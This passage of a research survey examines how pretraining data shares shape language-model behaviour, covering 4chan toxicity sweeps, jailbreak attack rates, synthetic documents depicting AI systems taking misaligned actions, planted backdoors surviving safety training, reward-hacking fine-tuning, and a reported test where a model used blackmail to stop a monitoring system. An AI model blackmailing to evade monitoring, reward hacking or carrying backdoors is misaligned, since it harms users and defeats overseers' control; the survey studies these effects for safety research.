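The same paper includes one test that is closer to refusal. Li and colleagues attacked four models with an algorithm that searches for a string of text to make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the model with no 4chan posts and on 82% for the model with 10%. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5% respectively. This difference of 7.5 points has a standard error of about five points, so it could easily be due to chance.

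### Fitting curves to the toxicity scores

Li and colleagues did not fit a function to their scores, but the DPO columns allow a small test of how well a fitted curve could have predicted them. The test leaves out each of the five shares in turn, fits a curve to the other four, and predicts the missing score. The table shows the average error in points. The logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, with each score divided by 100.

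| Prediction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other four scores | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Straight line | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Logistic curve | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The line and the logistic curve predict little better than ignoring the 4chan share, and on RealToxicityPrompts the line does worse. Like the exponential in the data mixing law, neither can fall and then rise. A quadratic can, and it predicts much better, but these errors make it look better than it is because it has three coefficients for four data points and there was no reason to choose it before seeing the scores.

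Extrapolation is riskier still. Suppose a developer had tested only 0%, 5% and 10%, a natural range for an unpleasant source. A line through the three RealToxicityPrompts scores predicts an impossible −4 at a 20% share. A logistic curve predicts a plausible 5, but the measured score was 16.

### A critical share for recall

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a different pattern. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. They gave the trained model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is", and counted only exact matches as correct.

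The models had 70 million parameters and trained on 32 billion tokens. A set of 320,000 biographies made up between 10% and 45% of the text. The table shows average recall over three seeds.

| Share of biographies | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

At shares of 30% and above, recall varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about three points, so noise can't explain the change. The jump was even sharper for models with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies. Their recall was close to zero at shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, but reached 80% at a share of 40%. The team lacked the resources to repeat all of the larger runs with other seeds.

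A logistic curve fits the 70-million-parameter results fairly well if the developer has data on both sides of the jump. When each share is left out in turn and predicted from the others, the curve's average error is 3.3 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for a straight line. But a developer who had tested only shares up to 25% would have no warning of the jump. At a share of 45%, a straight line fitted to those four results predicts a recall of 1.2% and a logistic curve predicts 1.5%, while the measured recall was 58.1%. Adding the result at 30% raises the logistic prediction to only 19%.

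More training did not remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long with a biography share of 20%. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall stayed near zero. At shares above 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given recall was inversely proportional to the share. Below 40%, the number of steps grew at least exponentially as the share fell.

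An exact-match score can create a threshold by itself, as with greedy refusals, but it doesn't fully explain this one, since the validation loss on the biographies also changed abruptly. Developers may not avoid such thresholds by measuring log probabilities, because below the critical share these models had barely learned anything that a continuous metric could detect.

### Competition for capacity

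Gu and colleagues explain the jump by competition for a model's limited capacity to store information. Training pushes the model to store whatever reduces the average loss most. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items that have the most value per unit of weight.

Let $r$ be the share of biographies, and let $p$ be how often each fact comes up within them. Using one more bit of capacity on a biographical fact lowers the overall loss by $r\,p$. Using it on web text instead lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law, $C + A M^{-\alpha}$ for a model with capacity $M$, the biographies are worth learning only when

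$$r\,p > (1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The model does better by using all its capacity on web text until the share of biographies passes this point, when learning the biographies becomes a better use of capacity. Recall then rises steeply because the biographies all have the same format and appear equally often, so they all become worth learning at about the same share.

When $r$ is small, the inequality gives a power law for the critical share:

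$$r_{\text{crit}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The team tested the effect of model size with 10,000 biographies that together made up 1% of the text but differed in how often they appeared. For each model size, they measured the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. They had predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text, so the theory was approximately right. With the measured exponent, a model 100 times larger could learn a fact that appears about 200 times less often.

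This is a serious problem for proxy models, because a swarm of small models might show no effect of a source at any share the developer would consider, even though the full-size model would learn from it readily. Gu and colleagues draw this conclusion about choosing data with small models in general. If the proxy models all score about zero, there is no ranking for rank invariance to preserve.

Mixture proportions alone may also be too little information to predict behaviour. In another experiment with 410-million-parameter models, recall was near zero when the training data drew on all 1.28 million biographies. Discarding half of the biographies and repeating the rest more often raised recall to 37.5%, but keeping 62.5% of them left it near zero. A regression whose only inputs are source shares cannot represent this difference. For the forum question, it could matter whether the additional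 ten percentage points come from new threads or from repeating old ones more often.

### From facts to dispositions

The biography experiments measure memorisation, which is a capability rather than a propensity. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in two arithmetic tasks, so the phenomenon extends somewhat beyond rote learning. In one task, a 70-million-parameter model learned to pick the largest of 30 numbers with 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, too few for it to have memorised more than a tiny fraction of the possible lists. But these tasks also measure capabilities, and nobody seems to have tested whether a propensity, such as a tendency to refuse, has a critical share of this kind.

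The threshold for a disposition may be lower. A person's birthplace helps predict only the few sentences about that person, while a general pattern, such as how people turn down a request, helps predict every passage where someone does so. The general pattern therefore has a higher $p$ for about the same capacity. Tice and colleagues found that synthetic documents changed the misalignment rate at a share of about 1%, which is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't confirm it.

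The curve might also be smoother for real text. Gu and colleagues point out that facts in a varied dataset have many different thresholds, so the average over all of them could rise gradually even if the model learns each one suddenly. Forum threads are varied, but the refusal rate could still jump if refusal depends on only a few patterns.

### Two answers in an artificial language

A third sweep varied how often each of two competing behaviours appeared in pretraining. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied whether pretraining data affect the extent of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too.

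This is difficult to control in ordinary text, so the team built an artificial language. Each prompt contains a task label and a sequence of a few hidden "steps", which are shown to the model only as short strings of symbols. Every task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, one answer is the last step and the other is the first. The team declared one answer of each pair aligned and the other misaligned, so these labels don't indicate whether an answer is harmful.

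They trained four copies of GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, from scratch. The misaligned answers made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the pretraining examples. Each copy then had two further stages of training:

1. The team fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps on aligned answers to every task in every domain (a domain is a set of steps and the rules for how they follow one another).
2. They fine-tuned it for just eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

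The team measured the share of misaligned answers across the other 95 combinations of task and domain. When the last stage used the easiest task, this share stayed between 15% and 18% for all pretraining mixtures. When it used the hardest task, in which the model has to pick out all the steps that belong to a particular set, the share rose from about 7% to about 15% as the amount of misaligned pretraining data increased. The share also rose relative to the rate of misaligned answers on the combination used in the last stage, from 20% of that rate to 37%, so the increase is probably not just due to the final training having a stronger effect on models with more misaligned pretraining data.

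The effect of a given pretraining share depended on how hard the task was for the model, and a score averaged over easy and hard tasks would hide this. If this result holds up, a single coefficient for a source would be misleading even within one kind of behaviour.

The evidence is limited, though. Askin and colleagues trained one model per share, so they can't estimate how much the results vary between seeds. They also report the raw rate of misaligned answers in this experiment, whereas in their other experiments with the artificial language they subtract the rate measured before the last stage. Some of the rise could therefore come from misaligned answers that the 3,000 steps of alignment training didn't remove. The lowest share was 32.5%, so the sweep can't show whether there is a threshold at the lower shares that a minor source such as forum text would have.

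Askin and colleagues describe repeating this sweep in natural language as "computationally prohibitive" at the scale needed for meaningful statistics, and leave it as an open question. That is true for large models, but the 4chan sweep suggests that it is feasible for small ones. If each run took as much compute as a run in the 4chan sweep, six seeds at each of six shares would take at most about 7,000 GPU hours, about a third of one run by Tice and colleagues. However, such a sweep couldn't establish whether models of that size have dispositions worth measuring.

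One experiment varied the share in fine-tuning data. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama on text in which 50%, 10% or 1% of the documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The model's misalignment score was higher than the original model's at all three shares and rose slightly as the share fell, mainly because of one test in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system.

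### From a target back to a dose

A developer may care more about how much data a given outcome requires than about the outcome at a given share. For instance, they may want to know how much forum text the model needs before it refuses at least 90% of harmful requests. With the invented margin of $-6 + 60x$ from the discussion of thresholds, and greedy decoding, the required share would be 12.1%.

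Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, takes this approach to fine-tuning and asks how the answer changes with model size. The work is a single-author preprint. It defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource, such as training examples or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model's rate of bad behaviour below a fixed target. For each risk $r$, the burden follows a power law in the model's size $N$:

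$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

If the exponent $\alpha_r$ is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, so a developer whose safety budget is proportional to model size will find the target easier to reach as models grow. If the exponent is above 1, that budget will eventually be too small to reach the target.

Canale estimated the exponents on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using questions with two possible answers and the same fine-tuning recipe at every size.

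| Behaviour to correct | Exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.89, or 0.83 with extra seeds at the largest size | Undetermined |
| A planted backdoor | None | Undetermined |

The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Correcting its stated dispositions, the closest of these behaviours to self-description, would take about 11 times as much compute as in the smallest model (an exponent of 0.48). Correcting its false answers would take about a fifth less compute than in the smallest (an exponent of −0.05). The backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, has no meaningful exponent. Fine-tuning removed it within 128 to 256 examples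 when the trigger was known, but at four of the five model sizes it remained after safety training that didn't include the trigger.

These numbers are preliminary. The slopes for false answers and stated dispositions both get steeper towards the largest models, so the overall exponents may be too low for anything bigger. Canale shows that this happens whenever a burden is the sum of several power laws, because the fastest-growing part gradually becomes the largest. Both results were replicated in a second family of models with up to 14 billion parameters, but for stated dispositions this depended on the smallest model. The need to fit each behaviour separately is better supported, because a single curve for "alignment" would average over very different exponents.

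For pretraining, the nearest equivalent is the frequency law that Gu and colleagues measured. It describes how often a fact must appear for a model to reach 80% recall, and the required frequency falls as the model grows. No one seems to have measured a similar law for the pretraining data needed to reach a behavioural target.

If an outcome rises steadily with the data share, developers can also save training runs by searching for the share that meets a target. To search between 0% and 30% forum text, a developer could train a model at 15%, then at 7.5% or 22.5% depending on whether the first model met the target, and keep halving the range. Five runs would narrow the range to about one percentage point. In practice, seed noise would sometimes send the search in the wrong direction, so the later steps would need several models each.

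The search also assumes that exactly one share gives the target score. In the 4chan sweep, the ToxiGen score after DPO falls below 29 at a share of about 9% and rises above it again at about 19%, based on interpolation between the measured shares. With SFT alone, no share that Li and colleagues tested comes close to 29. Before searching for a share, a developer would need to run at least a coarse sweep over the whole range with the intended post-training.

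## Experiments that compare a few pretraining corpora

Most controlled experiments on pretraining data and behaviour compare a handful of models trained on different versions of a corpus. Some of the differences in behaviour are very large, so these experiments are the best evidence that pretraining data can change a model's dispositions. But they include too few models to show how behaviour changes across a range of proportions, and their results depend on several variables that are missing from a table of mixture proportions.

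### Documents about AI conduct

Tice and colleagues trained four main models, one run each, to test whether text about AI systems changes how often a model picks the misaligned action in a scenario. They trained the unfiltered model on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, they removed every document that a keyword list flagged as discussing AI or hostile machines (about 9% of the corpus) and repeated other documents to restore the original length. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI systems took the misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the aligned action in the other's.

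Language models wrote these documents in many forms, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The test included 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and for each one there were roughly 2,800 documents of each kind about a closely similar scenario. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect carries over to new scenarios.

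The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the article-based questions and 40% of the time on the textbook questions. These rates were 31% and 22% for the filtered model, 51% and 40% for the model trained with misaligned documents, and 9% and 6% for the model trained with aligned documents.

Seed noise is very unlikely to explain the drop from 45% to 9%, but the rise from 45% to 51% is less certain. The team's error bars of one or two points cover only variation across the eight versions of each question, because they couldn't afford to repeat the training with other seeds. When Chang and colleagues repeated training with different seeds in their study of refusals, a single model's refusal rate typically differed from the average for its corpus by 3.44 points. If the noise here is about as large, a six-point difference between two single models could be chance. There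 was also no such difference on the textbook questions.

The two sets of synthetic documents made up the same share of the training data and covered the same topic in the same range of formats, yet the model trained on one set had a misalignment rate more than five times that of the model trained on the other. To predict this difference, a regression would have to treat the sets as two sources. Developers often define sources by website or topic, as Olmix did when it divided web text into 24 topics, but a topic classifier would probably put both sets in the same category.

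Texts that portray AI favourably can differ greatly in their effects. In a smaller experiment on filtered data, Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of fiction in midtraining, at a share of 1% to 2%. The first was old novels rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The second was stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both lowered misalignment much less than the scenario documents did. The team suggests that this may be because many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, or because the scenario documents resembled the test. The textbook results are evidence against simple memorisation of the test scenarios, but the two sets of questions are fairly similar, since the same language model wrote both in the same two-choice format.

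### Extrapolating to twice as many documents

Suppose a developer wants to know what would happen if aligned documents made up 2% of the tokens instead of 1%. The article-based questions give two points to work from, 45% with no aligned documents and 9% with a share of 1%. A linear fit through them falls by 36 percentage points for each 1% of aligned documents, so it predicts

$$45\% - 2 \times 36\% = -27\%$$

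A fit in log-odds, the link function that keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, works with the odds of a misaligned choice. These fall from 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, to 0.09/0.91, or 0.099, which is a division by about 8.3. Another 1% of aligned documents would divide them by 8.3 again:

$$\frac{0.099}{8.3} \approx 0.012, \qquad \hat p = \frac{0.012}{1 + 0.012} \approx 1.2\%$$

The linear prediction is impossible, but the other one could also be wrong. Each fit has two coefficients, so it passes exactly through both points and there is no error to judge it by. A curve that flattens out at 8% can also pass through both points, and it would predict that doubling the documents has almost no effect.

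A third model at a share of 0.5% wouldn't help much, because the linear fit predicts 27% there and the log-odds fit predicts 22%, and seed noise could easily hide that difference. A model at 2% would be more useful, because the log-odds fit and the flattening curve differ by about seven points there.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of adding more data levels off. Tice and colleagues tested their models throughout midtraining and found that most reached their final misalignment rates early in the stage, so they think that much less synthetic data might have been enough. However, the models also first saw large numbers of multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so some of the early change could come from learning the format.

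The same experiments allow a weak check on whether effects add up in log-odds. Filtering alone lowered the misalignment rate to 30.9%, aligned documents alone lowered it to 9.2%, and a model with both had a rate of 4.2%. Adding the two effects in log-odds predicts 5.3% for that model, while adding them in percentage points predicts about −5%. But multiplying the two proportional reductions predicts 6.4%, which is also close, so the result rules out little besides the linear form. It also doesn't show what a larger dose would do.

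### When the model sees the documents

Tice and colleagues also trained models on the synthetic documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in an extra stage after it. The extra stage had one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Each late model was trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the 5.5 billion used for the main models. The table gives misalignment rates on the article-based questions. The last column gives the rates for the same models after post-training, with no description of an assistant in the prompt.

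| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered text | 45% | 35% |
| None, filtered text | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1% | 15% |

If only the overall share of aligned documents mattered, the late models should have had misalignment rates close to the unfiltered model's. Their share was about 0.09%, at which the linear fit predicts a rate of about 42% and the log-odds fit about 40%. The measured rates for the base models were 6% and 1%. Late misaligned documents also had a much larger effect than the same kind of documents spread throughout training. A fit would therefore need separate proportions for each training stage, since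 0.09% of all the tokens was 1% of midtraining and 50% of the extra stage.

Late insertion doesn't always have the larger effect. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents. In each reflection, a fictional assistant comments in the first person on the text so far and judges it by a written list of values, called a constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of all tokens. The team added them to every document a classifier rated as harmful and to an equally large random sample of harmless text.

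The team included the reflections in one model's training data from the start of pretraining, and in another's only during midtraining. Two comparison models were trained without them. All of the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning. The team tested them on AIRiskDilemmas, a set of two-choice moral dilemmas, and counted how often each model chose the risky option. In one dilemma, an AI system learns that researchers faked the results of a drug trial and can either report this or hide it so that patients keep access to the drug.

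At the larger of two training scales, the model with early reflections preferred the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections and 18 points less often than the model trained on ordinary text, so late reflections did not reduce that preference on this test.

When given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, however, both models with reflections complied less often than the comparison models, and the one with late reflections did at least as well as the one with early reflections. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals that a model learns in post-training. A developer concerned only with jailbreaks could therefore wait until midtraining to add the reflections, but improving behaviour on the dilemmas would require adding them from the start.

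These findings conflict with those of Tice and colleagues less than they seem to, since Minder and colleagues tested post-trained models. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13% for the model that saw aligned documents throughout and 24% for the model that saw them only in midtraining. But it was only 15% for the model that saw them after midtraining. Perhaps brief, concentrated training is enough when the documents closely match the test, whereas more general values take longer to learn. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

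### Start times from 0% to 100%

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing in more steps. It borrowed its interventions from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned some of them into example refusals, and marked harmful text with a special tag. These changes and a filter for unsafe text reduced attack success, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, from 38.8% to 8.4%.

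Sam and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, and introduced the rewritten and tagged text after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Until then, they used only text that a classifier had rated as safe. They trained a fourth model, labelled 100%, entirely on text rated as safe.

With ordinary random decoding, attack success was lowest for the base models that started at 20% or 60%, and highest for the model that saw only safe text. The order was similar after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% gave the best results. A fit that is linear in start time couldn't represent a best value in the middle.

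The best start time also changed with the decoding method. Sam and colleagues tried a search that generates several continuations at once and drops those in which the model is most likely to produce the harmful tag next. With this method, attack success was lowest for the model whose interventions began at 0%, presumably because it had the most training with the tag.

The paper plots attack success but doesn't tabulate the values. It shades the spread over five seeds around each curve for ordinary decoding, but according to its appendix, the team averaged over five sampled outputs, so the spread probably reflects random decoding, not repeated pretraining. Each pretraining run used 32 processors for six or seven days. There was apparently only one run per start time, so the curves can't show whether a difference between 20% and 60% would persist with a different pretraining seed.

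Sam and colleagues also acknowledge that starting the interventions earlier means training on more text with interventions. A model that starts at the beginning trains on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts 60% of the way through training does so for 240 billion. The effect of timing is therefore hard to separate from the effect of amount. Minder and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the same reflections in both models.

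### Post-training as a modifier

In the table of misalignment rates, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout did worse than the unfiltered model before post-training (51% against 45%) but better after identical post-training (27% against 35%). A fit to base models would not predict this reversal. In log-odds, the effect of the misaligned documents changed from +0.24 to −0.38. The effect of aligned documents stayed negative but shrank from −2.1 to −1.3.

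On the textbook questions, the two base models were level, but after post-training the model with misaligned documents had the lower rate. It had the lower rate on both sets of questions with all four system prompts that Tice and colleagues tried, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain the result. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which would fit the reversal under steering in the 4chan experiments. However, the comparison rests on a single pair of models, and the one with misaligned documents became much more aligned in the first part of midtraining, although it was still seeing such documents at the same rate as before. The team couldn't find a reason for this. The reversal also depends on timing, since the models that saw misaligned documents late were worse than the unfiltered model both before and after post-training.

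Post-training can also determine whether a pretraining effect is visible. In their main experiments, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant expressed the reflections' values in a similar style. They then fine-tuned on the same prompts with the ordinary answers from the original datasets. The early reflections reduced risky choices in the dilemmas only when the models were fine-tuned on the matching answers. The team calls this connection between the pretraining persona and the finished assistant "persona binding".

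The matching answers alone do not explain the gain, because every model received them and the model trained on ordinary text gained much less. The team also removed all fine-tuning examples that cited a particular article of the constitution, then tested whether the model would still cite it. The model with early reflections did so at 21% of its normal rate, averaged over five articles, while the model trained on ordinary text never did. The first model's citations must therefore have come from pretraining.

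Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety prompts in post-training from 0% to 60%, which had a different effect from changing the style of the answers. Jailbreak success fell sharply once they included some safety prompts, and raising the share above 5% helped little more. Results on the dilemmas hardly changed. When the team continued to train the finished models on chemistry texts, the success rate for one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in a small amount of the original safety data brought the rate back to about 2%.

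In the same paper, SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues developed, refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. Its base model refused 17.3% when Minder and colleagues gave it their own fine-tuning instead. Their small models, which had different kinds of reflections but identical fine-tuning, refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. Changing the post-training of one base model therefore shifted refusals by about 16 points here, while changing the pretraining reflections shifted them by less than four. A larger change to the pretraining data, such as adding forum text, might matter more, but a fit that ignored post-training would miss the larger of these two effects.

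### Personality questionnaires

Tice and colleagues report the clearest results on self-description in an appendix, where they gave their models the TRAIT personality questionnaire. They told each base model that it was an AI system and took the most probable of the four answers. The model trained on aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than both the unfiltered model and the model trained on misaligned documents. Differences on the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, were minimal, even though the documents changed the misalignment rate by 36 points.

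The filtered model scored higher on the negative traits than the unfiltered model, even though it had a lower misalignment rate. Random answers score 50% on TRAIT, and the filtered model's scores were closer to this level on all the traits. The team thinks it had learned little about how an AI system should answer. In a regression, its higher psychopathy score would appear as an effect of removing text about AI, although the model may only have been answering at random more often.

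Post-training removed most of the differences on the negative traits. A developer could therefore fit a function that accurately predicts how base models describe themselves and still learn little about the finished assistant. However, the same models' misalignment rates remained far apart, so some effects of the pretraining data survived post-training.

### Effects that appear only at larger scale

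Minder and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model with early reflections scored than the one with late reflections at each scale. In the two constitution tests, the model must pick the one option out of four that complies with the constitution.

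| Outcome | Smaller scale | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risk dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
| Constitution test, hard questions | About 7 | 14 |
| Constitution test, all questions | Gain | Similar gain |
| Jailbreak resistance | None, or slightly worse | None, or slightly worse |

The gain on the risk dilemmas over ordinary pretraining grew from about 2 points to 18. A developer using the smaller models as proxies would probably have concluded that the reflections had no effect on risky choices, but would have reached a reasonable conclusion about jailbreaks.

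The larger models had nearly twice as many parameters and were trained on five times as many tokens, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. With only two scales, it also can't show whether the gain on the dilemmas grows smoothly or appears suddenly. Minder and colleagues find the growth of the gains encouraging, but say it is an open question whether their findings hold at the scale of frontier models.

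### What a fit would need

Taken together, these experiments suggest that a fit for behaviour would need content, timing, scale, the post-training recipe and the outcome, as well as the proportions. One way to write such a fit is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \sum_{c}\sum_{t}\beta_{c,t}\,r_{c,t}$$

where $p$ is the rate of some behaviour and $r_{c,t}$ is the share of content type $c$ in training stage $t$. All the coefficients are specific to one outcome, one post-training recipe and one scale. The formula is still too simple, because it assumes that the shares have no interactions and that each affects the log-odds in a straight line. But it already has many more coefficients than a fit for loss that uses one share per source. With five sources and two stages there are ten components, so the Olmix rule of $3(m+1)$ suggests 33 runs instead of 18, before any allowance for the extra noise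 in behaviour.

Some of these variables take more compute to study than others. A developer can measure another outcome on existing models, and can try another post-training recipe without pretraining again. Changes to content, timing or scale require new pretraining runs, which use most of the compute.

A developer who only wants to compare mixtures for one model can reasonably leave most of these variables out of the fit. The developer will usually have chosen the source definitions, training schedule, post-training recipe and tests before choosing the proportions. If every model in the swarm shares those choices, their effects become part of the fitted coefficients. The fit could then be used to predict whether 15% forum text leads to more refusals than 5% in that pipeline, even if the answer would be different at another company. Fits for loss have the same limitation, since their coefficients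 also depend on the data and training setup, and developers still find them useful.

This reply seems right for content, timing, post-training and outcome, as long as they stay fixed. For instance, "forum text" has to mean the same selection of threads in the proxy models and in the final run, because a new quality filter could change the text's effect even if its share of the data stayed the same. But the developer can't hold scale fixed, because proxy models are deliberately smaller than the model of interest. A partial solution is to train a few of the mixtures at a second, larger size and check whether the behaviour changes in the same direction and by a similar amount.

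Post-training recipes also tend to change after pretraining has finished. When they do, the developer can apply the new recipe to the swarm's existing base models and fit the function again. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, post-training a model took about 4% of the compute needed to pretrain it, so refitting this way would take far less compute than building a new swarm.

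## Proxy metrics taken from model probabilities

Holding the post-training recipe constant doesn't remove the noise and thresholds that make refusals hard to count in small models. A developer can partly avoid this problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to a refusal instead of counting the refusals it produces. In the invented example of a step, the log-odds margin rose steadily with the forum share even where greedy decoding produced almost no refusals. But the developer would still need evidence that probabilities measured in small models predict how a larger model behaves. So far, researchers have tested this only for capabilities.

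### Ranking corpora with small models

The largest test is *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). They trained 1,050 models, using three random seeds for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters. The corpora differ in their sources, filtering and deduplication. One corpus leaves out Reddit, and three combine the same two datasets in different proportions.

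The team's measure of success was decision accuracy, which Heineman and colleagues later adopted for their work on noise. For every pair of corpora $(A, B)$, let $\hat y_A$ and $\hat y_B$ be the small models' scores, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the scores of models with one billion parameters, averaged over three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which both differences have the same sign:

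$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\mathrm{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, and the bracket counts as 1 when the signs agree and 0 otherwise. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half right. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models got about 80% right on the average of ten benchmarks, although each of these models took only about 2% of the compute for a large model. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating a trend from several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at a single size.

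Results varied widely across the benchmarks in this average. Very small models were enough to rank corpora on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but on BoolQ the only models that ranked corpora much better than chance were partly trained copies of the large models.

Accuracy is a poor measure for a small model that gets most questions wrong, so the team also tried scores based on probabilities. The table shows how these scores work for an invented question. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.020 and the three wrong answers 0.030, 0.010 and 0.004.

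| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the right answer | 0.020 |
| Total probability | Sum over all four answers | 0.064 |
| Normalised correct probability | Right answer divided by the sum | 0.31 |
| Margin | Right answer minus the likeliest wrong one | −0.010 |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right answer is the likeliest | 0 |

If a better corpus raised the right answer's probability by 40%, to 0.028, accuracy on this question would still be zero.

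At most small sizes, correct probability and total probability predicted the ranking at least as well as any other score. On two programming benchmarks, switching from accuracy to correct probability raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. Once the small models used at least about a tenth of the large models' compute, accuracy, the margin and the normalised probability tended to predict the ranking better than correct probability and total probability, whose decision accuracy sometimes fell.

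Total probability works as a proxy even though it counts wrong answers as much as right ones. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text on the subject a model was trained on. This makes it useful for predicting knowledge, but it could be misleading for behaviour. For example, a corpus full of arguments about whether chatbots should refuse could raise the probability of both refusals and compliant answers.

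### Why the alternatives matter

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a score that includes the wrong answers is harder to predict because the probabilities of those answers also change as models grow. A forecast of the model's choice has to predict those changes too. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute, within a family of models, for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the available answers, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

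The developer therefore has to choose between a probability that is easy to predict and a margin that is closer to the behaviour. The choice of target matters in mathematics. Heineman and colleagues found that scoring by bits per byte instead of each benchmark's usual score improved decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks for predictions from 150 million to one billion parameters. On the Minerva MATH problems, decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. Magnusson and colleagues, however, found that decision accuracy on mathematics stayed near chance when they used correct probability.

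The two results are compatible if they measure different things. Heineman and colleagues' definition uses the same score at both model sizes, so their 90% means that bits per byte in small models predict bits per byte in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues predicted the number of problems solved. When they used correct probability for the target as well as the predictor, their decision accuracy on mathematics rose above 80%. A developer could make the same mistake with refusal by showing that the margin in small models predicts the margin in large ones, but never checking it against actual refusals.

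### How Olmo 3 chose its measures

The Allen Institute for AI used these findings to develop Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an "easy" suite of tests for models below about one billion parameters, which scores the bits per byte of correct or human-written answers. Larger models are tested on a "main" suite with the usual scores. Olmix uses bits per byte in the same way as the "easy" suite.

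The team chose the tests in three steps:

1. They grouped tasks that ranked 70 existing models in similar ways, so that one unusual task would have less influence on a decision.
2. They checked at which amounts of training compute each score started to improve and at which it stopped.
3. They calculated each task's signal-to-noise ratio, and dropped or set aside the noisiest tasks.

The tasks they dropped included BoolQ, because models usually swung between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no". A small model's refusals could swing the same way, which would be a reason to prefer the margin to the count of refusals.

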